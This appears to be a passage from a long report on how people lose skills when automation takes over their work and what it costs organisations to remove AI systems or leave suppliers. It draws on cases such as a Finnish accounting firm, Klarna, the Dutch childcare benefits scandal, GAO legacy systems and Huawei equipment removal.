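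Bainbridge had expected both physical skill and knowledge to fade, and this study supports her mainly on knowledge. But hand control can also fade. In their reply about the colonoscopy study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), who had 126 airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, since a pilot can drift measurably from the ideal path and still fly well enough for an examiner to call the skill mostly intact.

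Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automation, so some of the differences could have other causes. If the pattern is right, rules on manual flying may do little to maintain pilots' navigation and diagnosis skills. AI is now taking over work such as sorting insurance claims and planning radiotherapy, which is nearly all reasoning. By the same pattern, those skills should fade more like navigation than like steering. Reading scans is harder to place because it depends partly on a trained eye.

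### How quickly people relearn

Psychologists have studied forgotten skills for over a century, mostly in people who stopped doing a task altogether. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. People who had just finished training had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, their performance was down by about 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person did worse than roughly 92% of people had done at the end of training. Performance declined more on mental tasks and tasks that demanded accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks that demanded speed, which fits what Casner and colleagues saw in pilots.

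Medical skills can fade faster. Yang and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of health workers trained in advanced life support, the emergency treatment of cardiac arrest, and found that knowledge and skills declined within six months to a year after training, with skills declining first. Resuscitation is physical, but it also requires remembering the right steps in order under pressure, and health workers seldom practise it on real patients.

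Relearning is usually faster than learning for the first time. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced a measure of this in 1885, known as savings:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn.

Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and relearned them after various delays. Relearning took about 34% less time than the original learning after a day, and about 21% less after a month, even when he could recall very little. For some physical skills the savings are much larger. Fleishman and Parker (1962) trained people on a task that resembled flying by instruments and tested them again up to two years later. They had lost little of the skill and soon regained what they had lost.

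Professional judgement is probably retained better than meaningless syllables and worse than steering, but nobody seems to have measured how well. That figure would change the recovery times in Lambiotte's model, where people who have lost a skill are treated as complete novices and need eight weeks to reach 80% of expert output. Savings of 21% would cut that to a little over six weeks, and savings of 50% would cut it to four. A trainee who has only ever worked with AI has no savings. Two hospitals whose staff score equally badly without AI could therefore recover at very different speeds, depending on how many of those staff were once good at the job.

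The research on forgetting may not carry over to AI. People who work with AI still see scans, claims or code every day, which should slow the decline compared with a year without practice. But they may also pick up habits that get in the way later, such as waiting for a box to appear on the screen. Retraining would then have to break those habits as well as refresh the skill.

No study appears to have shown that people lost a skill while using AI and then tracked how fast the same people regained it. Pedersen and colleagues came closest, but they can't show that any skill was lost. The logic-puzzle experiment has only one round of tests after AI use, and Shen and Tamkin gave a single quiz. AI companies hold a lot of data, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that datasets with millions of observations of how people use AI lack measures of what they learn. Most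 experiments that do measure learning have about a thousand participants or fewer.

### A study that could settle it

The best test would start with people who have used AI for at least a year, randomly assign half of them to stop while the rest carry on, and then keep testing people's skills without AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person works with and without AI for separate periods, in random order. These would improve on a before-and-after comparison, but skill lost in one period would carry over into the next and blur the results.

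Breast-screening readers would be good subjects. Some would stop using AI while others continued. All of them would be tested without AI, on a different set of old mammograms each time: before their hospital adopted AI, just before the withdrawal, on the first day after it, and after one, four and twelve weeks. A drop between the first two tests would suggest that they had lost skill, especially if readers at hospitals without AI showed no such drop. If the readers who stopped using AI then did better than those still using it, that would indicate recovery. The researchers would need to record speed as well as accuracy, or they would miss the kind of loss that the dosimetrists described. Because the tests also give readers practice, some readers should take only the last one.

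Colonoscopy would be less suitable, because one colonoscopy says so little about skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers need roughly

7.84 × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / 0.06² ≈ 820

colonoscopies in each group for every test, and more if results vary a lot between endoscopists. With 19 endoscopists in a group, that is about 43 each. At the pace of the Polish centres after the AI tool arrived, each test would take nearly eight weeks, and the researchers would miss any recovery that took less than a month. A set of 60 mammograms, chosen to include plenty of cancers, gives a usable score much sooner.

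If the readers regained their old speed and accuracy within two weeks, deskilling would pose little risk to a hospital that had a few months' notice of a withdrawal and still employed enough readers. If they were still well short after twelve weeks, hospitals would need to rewrite any exit plan that names the same staff as the fallback. The study should also compare readers who have used AI for one year with those who have used it for five. Much slower recovery after five years would support the view that dependence builds with time and give hospitals a rough deadline for acting. Trainees who have never read scans without AI would need a separate group, because their results would measure how long it takes to learn the job from the beginning.

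## What happens when organisations switch automation off

Nobody has run a study like that, but a Finnish company unintentionally created roughly those conditions in 2015, when it dropped accounting software its staff had relied on for years. They had to go back to doing much of the work by hand. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues describe the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and, in more detail, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The researchers had gone to the company to ask about automation in general, and learned only during the interviews that experienced accountants were struggling with a task the software used to do.

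### An accounting firm without its software

The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books for other organisations, including energy companies with complex assets. Its work includes fixed-asset accounting, which spreads the cost of machines, vehicles and buildings over several years. This is unusually difficult in Finland because a client's accounts and its tax return often use different amounts. If a client buys a machine for €100,000, it might write off €10,000 a year in its accounts but deduct 25% of the remaining value each year on its tax return. After two years, the depreciation totals €20,000 in the accounts and €43,750 (€25,000 + €18,750) on the tax return. Somebody has to record the €23,750 difference and carry it forward, and do the same for every other asset. Otherwise, the mismatch can grow for years and become very hard to trace.

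The software did nearly all of this. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The software calculated the amounts, kept up with changes in tax law and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The firm used it for seven years according to the 2023 paper, or more than ten according to the 2018 paper.

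The firm dropped the software, which was working properly, because senior managers wanted all the firm's accounting on one central system. The system they chose had no functions for fixed assets. They didn't realise how much the old software did or how heavily the accountants relied on it. The accountants asked for certain features in the new system, but they couldn't list everything they needed because they didn't know everything the old software did. One accountant recalled that the firm had left out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated depreciation differences.

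After the switch, the accountants had to manage fixed assets in Excel, and some didn't know that allocating the differences was part of the job. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. According to the 2018 account, nobody had allocated the differences for two years. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm corrected them in time to avoid penalties, but it needed consultants from the company that made the old software. The one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge of the rules up to date had disliked the decision and left soon after.

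The accountants relearned the work in several ways. They could still open old client records in the discontinued software, so they compared its past results with their own calculations to work out its logic. They studied the software's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own manuals. The firm ran workshops on example cases and made outside courses compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision, their skills were clearly improving. One accountant who had mostly done general bookkeeping was spending most of her time on fixed assets.

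The firm recovered partly because its work could tolerate a long delay. Accountants can correct a balance sheet a year later, which radiologists can't do for a missed tumour. The firm could also hire experts from the supplier it had just left. If that supplier had gone bankrupt instead, the firm might have had neither those experts nor the time to find others.

Lost skill is only part of the explanation. One accountant had extensive experience from before the software and still felt unsure how to manage fixed assets without it, but another had never done so and was learning the job for the first time. A full list of the software's functions, drawn up before the switch, might have prevented the worst errors even if nobody's skills had improved.

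The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost skill themselves, and nobody tested the accountants before or after the change. But people outside the firm noticed the errors in the balance sheets, so the case doesn't rest entirely on what staff remembered. The case is still the closest thing to direct evidence of what happens when an organisation returns to human work after years of relying on a machine.

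### How the loss went unnoticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues turned the case into a causal-loop model, a diagram of how factors in an organisation affect each other over time. The model starts with a burdensome task. Staff can reduce the burden slowly, by practising until the task becomes easy, or immediately, by handing it to software.

In this firm, handing it over worked very well. Errors became rare and the tax office had fewer questions, so the accountants stopped worrying about the task. This complacency weakened three kinds of attention:

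- They lost track of what the task involved. The software could explain its calculations, but they rarely looked.
- They stopped keeping up with the rules. One accountant tuned out during training on new tax law, because the supplier would build the changes into the software anyway.
- They stopped checking results. One pasted the software's suggested answers straight into replies to the tax office.

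With less attention, skill faded, which made the task harder to do unaided and gave the accountants even more reason to rely on the software. The loop runs like this:

more reliance → more complacency → less attention to the task → less skill → a heavier burden without the software → more reliance.

In a second loop, the software improved the firm's performance, so managers saw no reason to spend effort on maintaining skills. The firm had a policy that made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and passing the knowledge on, but it only encouraged the others to attend and never assessed what they knew. Someone reading the policy could easily have concluded that the firm had the risk under control.

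Neither the accountants nor their managers noticed the loss because they only ever saw the work done with the software running. The hospital administrators in the radiotherapy study missed the problem for the same reason. The accountants' loss came to light when the head of the unit, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from and was told they came from the software's report. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that managers look for lapses in the three kinds of attention, since skill itself is hard to measure. A manager could ask simple questions like the unit head's every month with almost no effort.

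The software's explanations also made the accountants feel safer not checking how it reached a number, because they knew they could look it up. Explanations may help people stay skilled if they read them, but a supplier that offers them without ensuring that people read them could be making complacency worse.

Lambiotte's model of lock-in assumes that people copy colleagues who earn more. Nobody in this model has to make a choice, and people get less warning when the software works better. A system that made regular, visible mistakes might keep its users in better practice.

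The model is only a plausible account of one case. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues adapted an existing template, "shifting the burden", to events that had already happened. They didn't quantify any of the causal links, and they say they can't tell when in the seven years the skill was lost. They checked the model with practising accountants, who found it useful and recognisable, but that doesn't show that the causes are right. They also expect the feedback loops to be weaker in professions such as medicine, where outside pressure to stay competent is stronger.

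### Companies that took people back

Reports of companies regretting AI-related job cuts became common in 2025 and 2026. Three of the best-known cases are at Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Ford.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched an AI customer-service assistant in February 2024 and said it was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. About 15 months later, it began recruiting customer-service staff again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that using the chatbot to cut costs had gone too far, according to the Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…* (Bussewitz, 2026). Klarna kept the chatbot. A spokesperson said the company was directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people, and that customers needed human agents for complex and sensitive cases (Hong, 2026, *'AI rebounding'*).

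The Commonwealth Bank reversed course much sooner. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new AI voice bot was taking calls, and claimed the bot had reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. After the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank admitted in August that the jobs were not redundant, apologised, and let the staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other roles and leaving. The bank had misjudged how much work the bot would save, but it kept the bot.

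In June 2026 Ford said that its automated quality checks had not performed as well as it expected, and that it had turned to about 350 veteran engineers. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), a blog post, says that Ford hired, promoted or brought back these engineers over the preceding three years, and that many of them were former employees. They look for likely faults before a part reaches the factory floor. Charles Poon, a vice president, said the company had wrongly assumed that it could feed design requirements to an AI system and get good quality. Ford's chief executive put the benefit to warranty and recall costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But Ford also credits AI with part of the improvement, so outsiders can't tell how much is due to the engineers. None of these accounts includes how long the automated checks had run before Ford started adding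 people.

So all three companies supplemented their AI systems with people, and none of them shut the AI down. The cases show that a company can undo a job cut, at least within a year or two, but not that it could do without the AI. If Klarna's chatbot had disappeared in May 2025, a few new agents could not have taken over work that, by Klarna's own estimate, would take 700 people.

### What the rehiring surveys count

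Surveys could show whether such cases are typical, but most come from companies that sell services to employers, and they count different things.

| Survey | Who answered | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHL, June–July 2026 | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 16% said AI had replaced them and their employer later asked them back | Staff assessments |
| Robert Half, July 2026 | US hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI | 32% had reinstated the same or similar roles | Recruitment |
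| Careerminds, 2026 | Organisations that had made AI-led layoffs | 68% had refilled at least a quarter of the roles | Support for laid-off staff |
| Gartner, October 2025 | 321 customer-service leaders | 20% had reduced staff while adopting AI | Research and advice |
| Forrester, reported August 2026 | Employers | 55% regretted laying people off for AI | Research and advice |

SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) explains that SHL paid a research firm to survey 1,029 people in the US and 1,007 in the UK online. Of all the American respondents, 19% said that their employer had laid them off or replaced them with AI and then asked them to return. The headline of Hong's article presents this as one in five American workers replaced by AI being asked back, but those workers are a much smaller group than all the respondents.

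The correct reading is even harder to believe. About 160 million people have jobs in the US, so 19% would mean that roughly 30 million were replaced and invited back. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025, and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. The survey's figure is more than 170 times those two counts combined. Employers never announce many cuts, and some don't mention AI when they do, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Some respondents may have been thinking of a change of duties or a lost freelance contract.

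The survey also counts invitations, so it doesn't show how many people went back. It left out anyone who lost a job to AI and was still unemployed, and it relied on workers' beliefs about why they had lost their jobs. The one-in-five figure suggests that many workers believe they lost a job to AI and were then asked back, but it doesn't measure how often companies reverse AI-related cuts, let alone how often they remove AI.

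The answers about terms are more useful for estimating what a return would cost. Of those who had been asked back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted job security guarantees and 40% wanted to know how the company would use AI in their role. Only 8% said they would refuse under any circumstances. People may respond differently to a real offer, but these answers suggest that a company can get many former staff back if it pays enough and asks soon enough.

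Robert Half's figure has a more sensible denominator, since it covers only organisations that had cut jobs because of AI. But 39% of the managers who had reinstated roles gave growing demand as a reason, and demand could lead to rehiring even if the AI worked perfectly. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that an earlier Robert Half survey of 2,000 hiring managers found a rate of about 29%. The Careerminds figure in Tilo's *AI rebounding will cost more* (2026) is more than twice as high. It combines the 33% of organisations that had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles with the 36% that had refilled more than half. Tilo gives no sample size, so it is hard to say which survey is closer to the truth.

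*Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports Forrester's 55% figure without the sample size or the wording of the question. The figure also measures regret, and employers who regret a layoff don't necessarily reverse it. The widely quoted claim that companies will quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs is a forecast from Forrester's *Predictions 2026*, and Gartner's claim that by 2029 companies will rehire 30% of the employees replaced by AI is also a forecast.

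Forrester expects much of the returning work to go offshore or to lower-paid workers. It adds, in a report quoted in ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring*, that some employers will hire these people "under the guise of AI". If that happens, a company could hire as many workers as it let go without regaining the skills it lost. It would need to train the new workers, probably with fewer experienced colleagues to teach them.

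Most organisations may have had few job cuts to reverse. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their workforce, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later, and two-thirds saw little or no change. An organisation that still has all its staff can more easily remove an AI system, but it may still struggle. The accounting firm still had most of its accountants when it ran into trouble.

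### Cancelled government systems

Governments leave a better record than companies, because courts, auditors and journalists can often find out what happened. *Automating Public Services* (Redden et al., 2022), from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. These included systems for flagging possible benefit fraud, scoring risks to children and predicting crime.

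Agencies often dropped a system because they doubted it worked. In other cases they acted after lawsuits, critical press coverage or protests. This is good evidence that governments can stop automated systems, sometimes against their own wishes. But a list of cancelled systems can't show what proportion of government systems are cancelled, or how many faulty ones are still running. The study mainly covers why agencies stopped, with much less on how their staff managed afterwards.

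Agencies could probably return to human work easily after dropping many of these tools, because the tools ranked or flagged cases for officials who still made the decisions. An agency that switches off a risk score still employs its caseworkers. An agency would find it much harder to cancel a system that had been deciding claims by itself for ten years, after the people who used to decide them had left.

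The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, recounted in *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), shows how long the consequences of a cancelled system can last. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag benefit applications that might be fraudulent, and it treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, more than a year after the authority stopped using the algorithm. According to government reports from that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Strict repayment rules and officials' own decisions also caused much of the harm.

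### What a removed system leaves behind

Frimpong calls such after-effects "AI debris" and divides them into six kinds: lost public trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost skill, contaminated data, work routines still designed around the AI, and harm to people that nobody has put right. Each has a question that an auditor could ask, such as whether staff could do the original task competently today without the system (lost skill), or whether current records still contain the system's classifications (contaminated data).

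When an organisation returns work to people, the main problems are lost skills, contaminated data and leftover routines. For example, an insurer might remove an AI system that wrongly marked many claims as suspicious, but leave the marks in customers' files. The people who take over may then treat those customers as likely cheats, and a replacement model trained on the same files could repeat the mistakes.

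Problems of trust, responsibility and unrepaired harm come mostly from having used the system, and would exist even if it were still running. Families whom the tax authority had wrongly accused needed their money back whether or not it kept the algorithm. Calling all six problems "debris" is a useful reminder that switching off a system doesn't fix what it did, but it can make removal look more harmful than it is.

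The evidence behind the idea is thin in places, as Frimpong admits. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The tool learned from ten years of hiring, mostly of men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon dropped the project when it couldn't reliably correct the bias, though a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018. Frimpong suggests that recruiters could have kept habits they picked up from the tool, but this is a guess, because they had never relied on it alone and nobody has published an account of how Amazon hired afterwards.

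Frimpong also proposes a withdrawal checklist. An organisation would preserve the system's past decisions, look for contaminated data, compare its work procedures with those from before the AI, assess whether staff had lost skills, give people a way to challenge old decisions, and name someone responsible for any remaining problems. Frimpong doubts that many organisations would do this voluntarily, because it would create evidence of their own failures, and so suggests that regulators or large customers should require it, with some legal protection for organisations that report honestly, as aviation has for incident reports.

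These are sensible steps, but the skill check would often come too late. The accounting firm discovered the gaps in its staff's skills when clients started to complain. If it had looked for those gaps a year before the switch, it could have trained people while the software was still there to check their work.

### Why organisations keep failing systems

Many organisations never reach the point of switching automation off. Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what has already been invested "escalation of commitment". In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had chosen a division themselves, and then learned it had done badly, gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. The other groups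 gave the division under $10 million on average, including students who saw the same bad results after somebody else had made the first choice. No real money or jobs were at stake, but the comparison isolates the effect of feeling responsible for the first choice.

Something similar happens in real software projects. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed professionals who audit information systems and estimated that 30–40% of projects show some degree of escalation. Most of this research concerns projects still under development. A system already in daily use may be different, because people depend on it and keeping it may be sensible even if buying it was a mistake. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether a manager is keeping a system to avoid admitting an error or because they have worked out that removing it would be worse.

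Companies using AI have extra reasons to keep using it. More than half of Gartner's large clients have a target for savings through AI, according to a Gartner analyst quoted by SmarterArticles. A manager who removes the AI may miss the target, while the cost of poor work may come out of somebody else's budget. Investors may also have welcomed the job cuts. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that some companies reverse them quietly for that reason.

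Staw's result suggests a fairly easy precaution: have somebody other than the person who bought the system decide whether to keep it. The pressure to reverse has often come from outside, as it did from the union at the Commonwealth Bank and from courts and journalists in many of the government cases. But the person deciding can also be too far from the work. At the accounting firm, the managers who decided to drop the software didn't know what it did, while the accountants who used it begged to keep its functions. Whoever decides needs to hear from the people who would have to do the work without the system, even if they have become too attached to it to judge it fairly.

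### What the record leaves out

Known reversals tend to come early, so they are a poor guide to what would happen after ten years of automation. Klarna changed course after about 15 months and the Commonwealth Bank after a few weeks. At that point, many of the people who used to do the work are still in their jobs or easy to find, and they haven't had long to forget how to do it.

If a fifth of a company's available former staff retired, moved away or settled into jobs they wouldn't leave each year, about 76% could still come back after 15 months. After seven years, only 21% could, and most of those would be badly out of practice. The real rates will vary a lot between jobs, but a company that took its staff back in the second year would be wrong to assume it could do the same in the eighth.

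The evidence is also biased in the other direction, towards removals that went badly. When a company switches off an AI tool and carries on without trouble, journalists have no story to report and researchers rarely hear about it. The accounting firm became a case study because the change went badly. Unreported, successful removals may be common, especially where the AI did only a small part of a job.

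No list of reversals includes the organisations that would tell us most about lock-in, those that wanted to remove a system but couldn't. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that companies are reluctant to admit that their staff have lost skills, and a company that had given up on removing a system would have even less reason to talk about it. Regulators could fill some of this gap by requiring organisations in important sectors to report when they adopted an AI system, when they removed it or tried to, who did the work afterwards, and how long it took to return to normal.

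## How costly is it to leave a supplier or an old system?

Companies seldom admit that they want to leave a system and can't, but governments often have to. Auditors publish lists of public computer systems that agencies have failed to replace, and legislators have to vote on the money for removing equipment they no longer trust. Most of these records concern technology older than AI, but they are probably still the best guide to what leaving costs on a large scale. The economics of lock-in helps explain why an organisation may keep a worse product for years.

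### How a better product can lose

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose two AI coding tools compete, and half of firms prefer tool A while half prefer B. Each new user makes a tool more useful to the next user, perhaps by writing add-ons for it. If a firm's preference is worth 3 points and each extra user is worth 0.1, even firms that prefer B will choose A once A leads by more than 30 users. Firms arrive in random order, so the lead shifts randomly until one tool is more than 30 users ahead, and every later firm picks that tool.

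Arthur showed that chance events can lock an economy into an inefficient technology, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily reverse this. Economists disagree about how often this does serious harm, because a large enough loss gives someone a reason to pay for a switch.

In Arthur's model, other people's choices are what hold a user in place. A switching cost can tie a customer to a supplier even if nobody else uses the product. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of both effects, explain that switching costs give a supplier power over the customers it already has. A customer gains from leaving only if

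*g*/(1 + *r*) + *g*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *g*/(1 + *r*)ᵀ > *C*,

where *g* is the yearly gain from the alternative, *r* is the discount rate, *T* is the number of years the gain lasts and *C* is the switching cost.

Suppose a rival AI system would be worth €300,000 a year more to an insurer than its present one. The insurer expects the advantage to last five years and discounts at 8%, and switching would cost it €1.5 million. The gain is worth only about €1.2 million today, so the insurer stays, although a new customer with no switching cost would choose the rival. The old supplier could raise its price by about €75,000 a year without losing the insurer.

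Suppliers know this in advance, and Farrell and Klemperer describe how they compete for customers with introductory offers and price wars. These early discounts may make up for the higher prices a customer pays later. Farrell and Klemperer think such competition can sometimes work as well as ordinary competition but more often protects established suppliers. Even when the customer gets a fair deal overall, the discounts could discourage it from keeping the system removable, because the price looks lowest when the customer is deciding how much to spend on being able to leave.

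The result also depends heavily on *T*. If the insurer expects something better to overtake the rival after two years, the gain is worth only about €535,000. Fast progress in AI can therefore discourage a firm from changing suppliers, even though a better one is nearly always available.

### What the insurer would pay for

The table divides the insurer's €1.5 million into parts. The amounts are only illustrative, and a real firm's could look very different.

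| Part of the cost | Amount | What the insurer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €150,000 | Exporting and cleaning records, computing embeddings again |
| Prompts and tuned models | €400,000 | Rewriting prompts, fine-tuning the new model, testing |
| Connected software | €300,000 | Rebuilding links to claims, payment and customer systems |
| Security approval | €200,000 | Reviewing the new supplier, its access and its contract |
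| Staff habits | €250,000 | Training, and slower work for the first few months |
| Lost knowledge | €200,000 | Finding out why the old system works as it does |

The last item is the easiest to overlook. Suppose one of the insurer's prompts contains an instruction never to pay claims from a certain town automatically, and the person who added it has left. The reason might be a fraud ring that the police broke up years ago, or a legal settlement that still applies. Someone has to find out, or the insurer will either copy a pointless rule or delete one it needs. The Finnish accounting firm had the same problem when its accountants couldn't list everything their old software did.

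Some of these costs will arise even if the insurer stays, because its present supplier will eventually retire the model. If the insurer is about to spend the €400,000 on prompts and tuned models anyway, leaving costs only €1.1 million extra, which is less than the €1.2 million gain, so it should leave. A forced upgrade is therefore a good time to compare suppliers, and suppliers that often retire models may be making it easier for their customers to leave.

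If an organization returned the work to people, several of these costs would shrink or disappear. Staff could easily cost more than everything else combined, because the organization would have to hire people and retrain those who had lost the skill.

### Old systems in the US government

The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and cybersecurity. About 80% of this goes on running and maintaining existing systems, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), which audits the government for Congress. That share doesn't measure lock-in, since any organisation has to run the systems it has. GAO's lists of the systems most in need of replacement are more useful.

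In 2019 GAO examined 65 old systems and identified the ten most critical. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of them. The other seven were 23 to 59 years old and cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to run, according to FedScoop. *GAO Reconfirms Federal IT Must Be Modernized*, a summary by the campaign group Council for Citizens Against Government Waste, reports that agencies expected to finish four of the seven within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no plan for the last.

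For its 2025 report, GAO selected 11 of the 69 systems that agencies named as their most critical old ones. It found that eight use outdated programming languages, four have unsupported hardware or software, and seven have known security weaknesses. The Environmental Protection Agency can't fix the weaknesses in one of its systems without modernising it. Two Treasury systems use COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and assembly language, which closely matches a processor's own instructions. Fewer and fewer people have the skills to support either language.

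This is a form of deskilling, though it affects the engineers who maintain a system rather than the staff whose work the system took over. It raises the switching cost, because an agency can't safely replace code that nobody understands. But the gain from leaving also rises as a system ages, since repairs get more expensive and the security risk grows. If the switching cost rises as fast as the gain, an agency can pay more for the system every year and be no closer to leaving it.

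Many agencies also haven't worked out how to replace their old systems. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that two of the 11 systems, at the Defense and Energy departments, had no modernisation plan and six had incomplete ones. GAO warns that lacking a complete plan makes delays, cost overruns and failure more likely.

GAO deliberately selected the worst cases, so the success rate of three out of ten doesn't apply to government systems in general. An AI model is also unlikely to be in service for 59 years, but the prompts, rules and connections that a firm builds around its models could last much longer than the models, and people can forget the reasons for them just as easily.

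### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The agencies on GAO's lists had no firm deadline for leaving, but US telephone and internet companies that used equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE got one, along with public money. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounts in a joint report with the House committee on China.

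The switching-cost rule helps explain why. Each carrier would have paid the full cost of replacing its equipment, while most of the security benefit would have gone to the rest of the country. A small carrier had little reason to leave its supplier unless somebody else paid.

Congress agreed to pay in an act of 2019, but for years it provided too little. The carriers' approved estimates came to $4.98 billion. Congress appropriated $1.9 billion (38%) in 2020 and authorised the other $3.08 billion only in December 2024. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, borrowed the money in March 2025, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). It then raised the allocations of carriers with two million customers or fewer to their full estimates and gave them until 8 May 2026 to finish.

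By 15 June 2026, carriers had certified that the work was complete in 53 of 126 projects. Most of the others had received extensions. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026), a trade news report, says that 26 companies got more time on 1 May because of problems such as disrupted supply chains and slow permits. Earlier progress reports also mention bad weather and worker shortages. The final cost is still unknown. By the end of May the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, 30% of the original estimate, but more claims will surely follow.

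Much of the delay seems to have come from the funding shortfall. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reports that the number of completed projects rose from 13 in December 2025 to 53 in June, within about a year of full funding. But the deadline fell in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to the money and how much to the deadline. The carriers also had to keep their networks running while they replaced the equipment.

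A government that orders companies to remove an AI system could easily make the same funding mistake. It would avoid most of the physical delays, because replacing a language model doesn't require crews to climb towers in winter.

### Schleswig-Holstein leaves Microsoft

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has got much further with a removal it chose to make. It wanted to depend less on proprietary software, whose owner controls the code and the licences. It originally planned to move 25,000 computers used by officials and teachers from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, a free alternative, by the end of 2026, and to replace Windows with Linux, according to *German state planning to switch 25,000 PCs to LibreOffice*.

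Almost 80% of workplaces in Schleswig-Holstein's state government, excluding the tax administration, had moved to LibreOffice by the time the digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, announced the savings for 2026. It's FOSS's *Hurray! This German State Decides to Save €15 Million Each Year* reports that the state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees that year. The ministry put the one-off investment for 2026 at €9 million, which the savings would cover in about seven months.

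The real payback is slower, because the €9 million leaves out what the state spent in earlier years and probably much of its employees' time. According to slides published by DIHK, the German chambers of commerce, the state moved 41,500 mailboxes, with nearly 139 million emails and appointments, to a new system and recorded about 2,000 incidents, or one for every 21 mailboxes. Between January and August 2025, staff who helped colleagues through the change worked more than 16,000 hours, the equivalent of roughly 15 people full-time. The slides also list things built on Microsoft Office among the main challenges, and the workplaces that haven't moved yet may well be the hardest to move.

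Some employees have been slow to accept the new software, and heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* mentions early migration problems. It quotes a supporter of the project who thinks a one-to-one swap may run into trouble, while an administration that rethinks its procedures will do better in the end. That may be right, but rethinking procedures makes the project bigger, and an insurer that needs to leave an AI supplier within three weeks doesn't have time to redesign its claims department first.

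Schleswig-Holstein had years to prepare and an alternative that people could start using immediately. Its staff still knew how to write a letter or fill in a spreadsheet, so they only had to learn new menus. The case is good evidence that a large organisation can replace an entrenched supplier, but it has little bearing on handing an AI system's work back to people.

### The warning about Chinese AI models

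In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the joint report mentioned above. They warn that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models as carriers came to depend on Huawei. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes their warning that if these models become entrenched, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

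Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year. It also reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. These figures show extensive use of the models but don't measure how hard it would be to replace them.

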